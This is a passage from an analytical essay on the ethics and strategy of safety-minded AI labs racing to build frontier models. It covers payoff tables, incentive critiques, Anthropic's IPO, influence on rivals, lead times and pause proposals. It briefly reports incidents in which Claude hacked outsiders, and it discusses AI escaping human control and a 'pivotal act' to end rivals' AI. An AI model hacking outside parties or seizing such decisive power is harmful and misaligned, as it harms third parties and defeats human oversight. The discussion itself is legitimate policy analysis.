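If *p* is the chance that the other lab pauses, then pausing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is better only if *p* is above one half. Two labs that both want a mutual pause will therefore race if each thinks the other is more likely to race than to pause. Anything that raises *p*, such as inspections, makes a mutual pause easier to reach.

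Now suppose each lab is so sure of its own virtue that it would rather lead alone than have everyone pause, and scores leading alone 4 instead of 2. Racing is then worth 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 3*p* from pausing, so both labs race even if each is certain that the other will pause. Buterin fears this situation, which requires only that both labs believe they are the good guys.

Alexander can fairly reply that he ranks a mutual pause above a lead for his preferred side. It's less clear that the labs can give the same reply. Amodei favours a mutual slowdown, but in November he called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. Alexander's second choice, a lead for his side, also leaves out the less careful companies and other countries, which would have good reason to see it as a move in the race.

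### Judges with a stake in the answer

A person can accept the racing justification in principle and still doubt that AI companies are the right ones to apply it. In April 2023 the independent researcher Andy Matuschak complained in *Anthropic*, a page of his public notes, that *Core views on AI safety* didn't discuss anyone's incentives. He wrote that founders, funders, employees and the company itself would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that if Anthropic was claiming it would resist them, the claim needed an extended justification. He added that Anthropic hadn't explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work.

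Matuschak also quotes a comment from Oliver at Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong. Oliver thought Anthropic's plan was essentially to be the good guys, do a lot of capabilities research to earn a seat at the table, and then behave better than everyone else there. He didn't think the plan was doomed, but he thought it relied heavily on the character of Anthropic's leaders. He felt only slightly better able to judge their character than that of the people who had run FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 and had been a large investor in Anthropic. Without trust in Anthropic's leaders, he wrote, the company was just "adding another player to an AI arms race".

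The commercial stakes have grown a great deal since then. In September 2026, Karpf noted that Anthropic was claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. He thinks Amodei's fear of AI is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", citing as evidence that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went public on 19 November. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the offering was about $81 billion and that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day.

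Anthropic's strategy needs money, so even someone who sincerely believes in it might sell shares. Going public therefore doesn't by itself show that the company puts profit ahead of its fears about AI. A share sale also brings some extra openness because, as Fortune noted, companies must tell prospective investors about serious risks, perhaps including existential ones. But it gives many more people a reason to object if the company decides to stop development.

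Karpf makes a more specific case about the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside each lab. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, and Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because governments force them to. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the lab's employees earn will eventually apply to join them, and that evaluators on similar pay would depend on funders with a stake in Anthropic. He expects something like the relationship between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and Enron, the energy company it audited. Amodei's November proposal to make evaluators' access a legal duty addresses the objection about compulsion but not the one about pay.

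The day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed the "MisAnthropic Statement". The signatories complain that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". In *Suicidal Compassion*, the Center's director, Hendrycks (2026), charges that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Anyone who held that view would count a future without people as a possible success, and could not be trusted to estimate the risk to people. But the labs' published case doesn't depend on that view, because it treats human extinction as a catastrophe to avoid.

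Alexander has the best evidence against this charge. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he was discussing the danger of superintelligence in a 62-page debate on strategy. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of labs working with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalls that Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, kept returning to the question "How do we win?"

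Amodei's remedy in 2017 was cooperation, and he decided only later to found a competitor. He could hardly have foreseen a trillion-dollar company when he did, which counts against greed as the original motive. This history does less to answer Matuschak, who worried about how the company would behave under pressure to accelerate. Anthropic must decide with each new model whether to carry on, and an enormous amount of money now depends on that decision.

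Alexander also points to people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions. They are as frightened as those who stayed, so the fear doesn't depend on the pay. Their departures don't settle whether pay affects the decision to keep building, because those who stay may do so for the money, or those who come to think that building is wrong may leave.

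One Anthropic shareholder played down the effect of money in a comment on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, a LessWrong post. The commenter admitted to being "biased in a ton of ways", including by friends, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know, but thought the shares were only a tiny part of the bias. That may well be true, but it isn't very reassuring, because most of the other pressures also encourage staying, and an employee can't remove them by giving up shares.

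### What a builder would owe

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes a more careful position than many of the critics. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he asks whether a company may build something that could kill everybody because it expects to be more careful than its rivals, and whether earning billions from the work affects the answer. He says he has no confident answer, but he is confident that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence has "an even greater responsibility" to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances".

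A lab that says the race leaves it no better option is saying that the race is a disaster, so it should be working as hard as it can to end it. If it isn't, there is reason to doubt either its sincerity or its account of how trapped it is. This duty applies whether or not Williams was right about George. Even someone who thinks George should take the job can expect him to campaign for a ban on chemical weapons and to be truthful about what goes on in the laboratory.

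Soares thinks Anthropic falls short here, and one of his examples is about candour. In September the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. Hubinger had answered the same question in one sentence. Amodei's two essays calling for a slowdown count towards the duty Soares describes, but voters and lawmakers are unlikely to support binding limits on AI unless they believe the people building it are really afraid of it.

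## The disputed facts: speed, influence on rivals and alternatives to racing

Whether a careful lab should be in the race depends partly on its record. OpenAI was founded eleven years ago and Anthropic nearly six, long enough ago to check some of their defenders' claims: that the labs have done little to speed up AI development, that rivals adopt their good practices, that they will have time to spare when it matters, and that they had no better option.

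### Did the careful labs speed things up?

The case that they did rests mostly on GPT-3, which OpenAI trained before Anthropic existed. Amodei co-led the team. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, researchers at the time called a model large if it took a few dozen chips to train. Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver. Some colleagues argued for growing more gradually. Amodei responded with an early version of burning the lead, arguing that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately.

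OpenAI's head start didn't last. After it opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, DeepMind put more resources into language models, researchers at Meta asked their bosses to do the same, and interest grew at Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu. Executives moved more slowly. Google had invented the transformer, the design these models depend on, but its leaders rejected their head of research's proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model. They changed their minds only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for something so vaguely defined, and Hao concluded that before ChatGPT, nobody in Silicon Valley outside OpenAI was spending without limit on scaling either.

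This counts against the replacement claim, because Google had the method and the money but still held back for more than two years after GPT-3. Without GPT-3 to copy, it would presumably have waited longer. Critics who say that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by a few years are guessing, but Google's hesitation makes their guess reasonable.

Some defenders of the labs accept the speed-up and argue that it was good. They reason that chips improve every year, so developers could have scaled up language models much faster if the models had arrived later. Researchers would then have had less time to study the weaker systems, and the leading companies might not have cared about the risks at all. Critics answer that the boom itself paid for a lot of new chip production, so fewer chips would have been available after a later start than defenders assume. The strength of the defence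 also depends on what alignment research needs. People who think researchers learn mainly by working on real models will accept an earlier start in return for slower progress afterwards, while those who think the field needs a theory that holds for any kind of AI will want the extra years.

Anthropic showed more restraint when it held back the first Claude in 2022. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the delay lasted roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, and that one reason was doubt about being the one to "kick off a race". OpenAI started one anyway, so "someone else will do it" was true of Claude in 2022, partly because of GPT-3, although it had been doubtful for GPT-3 itself.

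Anthropic did not wish to advance the rate of AI progress in 2023, but it has since gone from following to leading. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first.

A month earlier Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, had drawn up nine complaints about the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints them. Four are about speed:

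- Anthropic has a team designing its own chips.
- It has made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power.
- It spends heavily on using that power to accelerate AI research.
- Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks.

Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for a slowdown. That may be so, but the ordinary business of a company with the leading model helps set the pace for everyone else.

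### Do rivals follow?

Calvin and Amodei were really arguing about the race to the top. After a draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked, Calvin wrote on 19 October that the company's response to the backlash was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei replied two days later with a long post on X, listing nine decisions that had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

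Most of the nine show only how Anthropic behaves. It refused to sell to companies controlled from China, clashed with the US Department of War, published extensive reports on its models and gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices on the list were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. They are good evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but Amodei's theory also requires competitors to act similarly. Anthropic is also giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, which would support the theory if OpenAI or Google then did the same because of it.

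Anthropic's biological safeguards may even be evidence against the claim that a careful lab raises its rivals' standards. Amodei said the safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. He has a serious reason to keep them, since the company has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. But if some customers prefer weaker safeguards, competition pushes standards down in this area.

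The delay to Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful class of model, is harder to classify. Anthropic had the first of these models in February 2026. Until June, it gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence while it built stronger safeguards. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a LessWrong post, credits the decision to withhold a new model with starting a lot of discussion and changing the political landscape. That would be political influence, which is very different from getting a competitor to hold back its own model.

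Laws give Amodei a better case, because competitors must follow them whatever they think of Anthropic. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic publicly urged the state to pass it, and Amodei says the company played a key role and argued for a stronger version when regulation was unpopular. A post on X defending Anthropic, which The Code archived, points out that the law exempts smaller companies and so slows down only the big ones. California might have passed a similar law without Anthropic, but this is the clearest example among the nine decisions of a change in what other developers must do.

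Export controls on chips can also affect rivals, by making it harder for Chinese developers to get hardware. But Anthropic's example seems not to have swayed its US rival OpenAI, which Mowshowitz notes stopped supporting the controls while Anthropic continued to.

Some of the best support for Amodei comes from a critic. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

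The most likely example of such an improvement has since become less impressive. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the safeguards a model must have to the dangers it could pose, and committed the company to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable policies by the following May, although the British government was also asking developers for them. Calvin complains that the third version of Anthropic's policy drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. He adds that Anthropic was the first company to write, alongside its main policy, a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally.

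Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. Some flexibility is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, but a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when stopping is inconvenient. Rivals that copied the original policy can also weaken their own versions.

Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have done better on Calvin's three remaining complaints. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, the company had blamed "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. It had also commented that "you can't do safety from second place". The third complaint concerned the draft bill, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill.

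Of these, the bill most damages the influence claim, because Amodei's best example of influence comes from state law. If the backlash helped produce his more state-friendly proposal in November, Anthropic's critics have about as strong a claim as Anthropic to have changed a frontier lab's conduct.

### How long a lead?

CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company intends to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then stop and use its lead to work on alignment. After that, it would finish building superintelligence and "gamble on a pivotal act", a single decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else's AI. Anthropic has not announced this plan. The plan depends on having a lead, which CA23 expects to be less than a month, based on the situation in late November 2026.

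That is much shorter than the time anyone says alignment needs. Amodei hopes a slowdown would add a year or two, which is at least twelve times as long. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

AI systems might do some of the alignment research. If they made it go twelve times as fast, a year's work would take a month. Even allowing for this, Lifland doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. Rivals would also have AI systems that do research, and could use them to catch up sooner.

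How long a leading lab could safely pause depends on which rivals are close behind. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February, and in October it said that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched them at cyber exploits, so the Chinese model was roughly eight months behind in that one skill. OpenAI or Google could be much closer. If the leading American labs all stopped together, as Alexander's fallback plan requires, they might have several months before a Chinese developer caught up, though even eight months is less than Amodei asked for. If one of them refused, the others might have only weeks.

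A lab can also use its lead for work that doesn't solve the problem of a model with goals of its own. The Mythos delay allowed time for stronger cyber safeguards, which were probably worth having, but they protect against people misusing a model.

CA23 also concedes that lasting safety is very hard to achieve and that Anthropic's strategy is one of very few fully worked-out plans for it. It grants that Anthropic's current models are "obviously" less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's, and that because people today aren't especially moral, there is some reason to want Anthropic to gather power. It also accepts that the strategy might be the best one available if the risk of misalignment is negligible. That last concession doesn't help much here, because a lab facing a negligible risk of misalignment has little need to stop and work on it.

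### Racing, leaving, or pausing first

A lab with almost no lead can still say that it has no choice, since others will race whatever it does. Katja Grace, who wrote the *Time* essay about the crowd on thin ice, argued that this doesn't follow. People may race because they have misunderstood their situation, so their racing doesn't show that racing is good for them. A country in an ordinary arms race can hope to win, but in an AI race the winner may be the AI itself, in which case even a purely selfish competitor can do better by going slowly while the other side races.

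Suppose that two labs each value coming through safely in first place at 10, level at 9 and in second place at 8, and that a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither races, 30% if one does and 60% if both do. These numbers are invented. On average this lab gets:

| | Other lab goes slowly | Other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab goes slowly | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 |
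| This lab races | 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 | 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 |

Going slowly is better in both columns, so the lab doesn't need to trust its rival or care about anyone else.

Different numbers can favor racing. If second place is worth only 3, going slowly against a racer is worth 2.1, and the lab should race too. Amodei's warning about authoritarian states is in effect a claim that second place is that bad. Racing is also better if a second racer adds little danger. If the risk is 35% when both race, racing is worth 5.85 and going slowly is worth 5.6. Assuming that a second racer adds little danger is another form of the replacement claim, because it means that most of the danger is coming anyway.

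The table treats the other lab's choice as fixed, but a leading lab can change it. Rivals learn what is possible from a new frontier model, as they did from GPT-3, and may be able to train their own models on its answers, which developers call distillation. If a lab's racing turns a slow rival into a fast one, the lab moves from 8.1 to 3.6 in the table. For the same reason, a lab that speeds up to build a lead may also help its followers advance, which would offset part of its gain.

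The temporary pause that Irving accuses Alexander of neglecting would work like this:

1. A frontier lab announces that it has stopped capability research. It may halt only its frontier training runs, or its small-scale capability research as well.
2. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It also offers to work with other companies and countries on adapting and strengthening that definition.
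3. It moves the affected staff to alignment research and products instead of firing them.
4. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, it resumes training.

This answers much of Alexander's objection. The company keeps its safety researchers and income, and doesn't give up the race forever. Irving says Alexander admits, deep in his post, that he is arguing against a weaker version. Mowshowitz accepts that extreme demands for labs to stop could damage the fallback plan, but expects reasonable ones to help it on balance.

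Irving and Alexander also disagree about which commitment a company would make more readily. By Irving's account, Alexander assumes that a company will more readily agree to pause if others do than to pause outright. Irving thinks it may not, because it would be promising to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies don't tend to do. Irving's plan to stop first is simpler, but it only postpones the difficulty, because the paused lab must eventually judge whether its rivals have responded, and it will be losing ground while it decides.

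*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* imagines a three-month pause that outsiders could verify. The post predicts "enormous pressure" on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow, because Altman and Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, have both said roughly that they would stop if the others did. It calls the scenario highly speculative, which seems right. Its precedent is the model that was held back from release, but holding back a finished model is a smaller sacrifice than stopping work on the next one.

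If CA23 is right about the lead, three months would be long enough for Anthropic to fall behind and, on Amodei's theory, lose much of its influence. But Alexander's main reason for not stopping now was to save the lead for later, and a lab that is only weeks ahead has very little lead to save.

Lifland would also have the United States pause first. It would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The danger is that China would use the talks to catch up, leaving the United States less room to stop later, when stopping might be worth more. The size of that danger would depend on how long the talks lasted and how quickly China could close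 the gap without new American advances to learn from.
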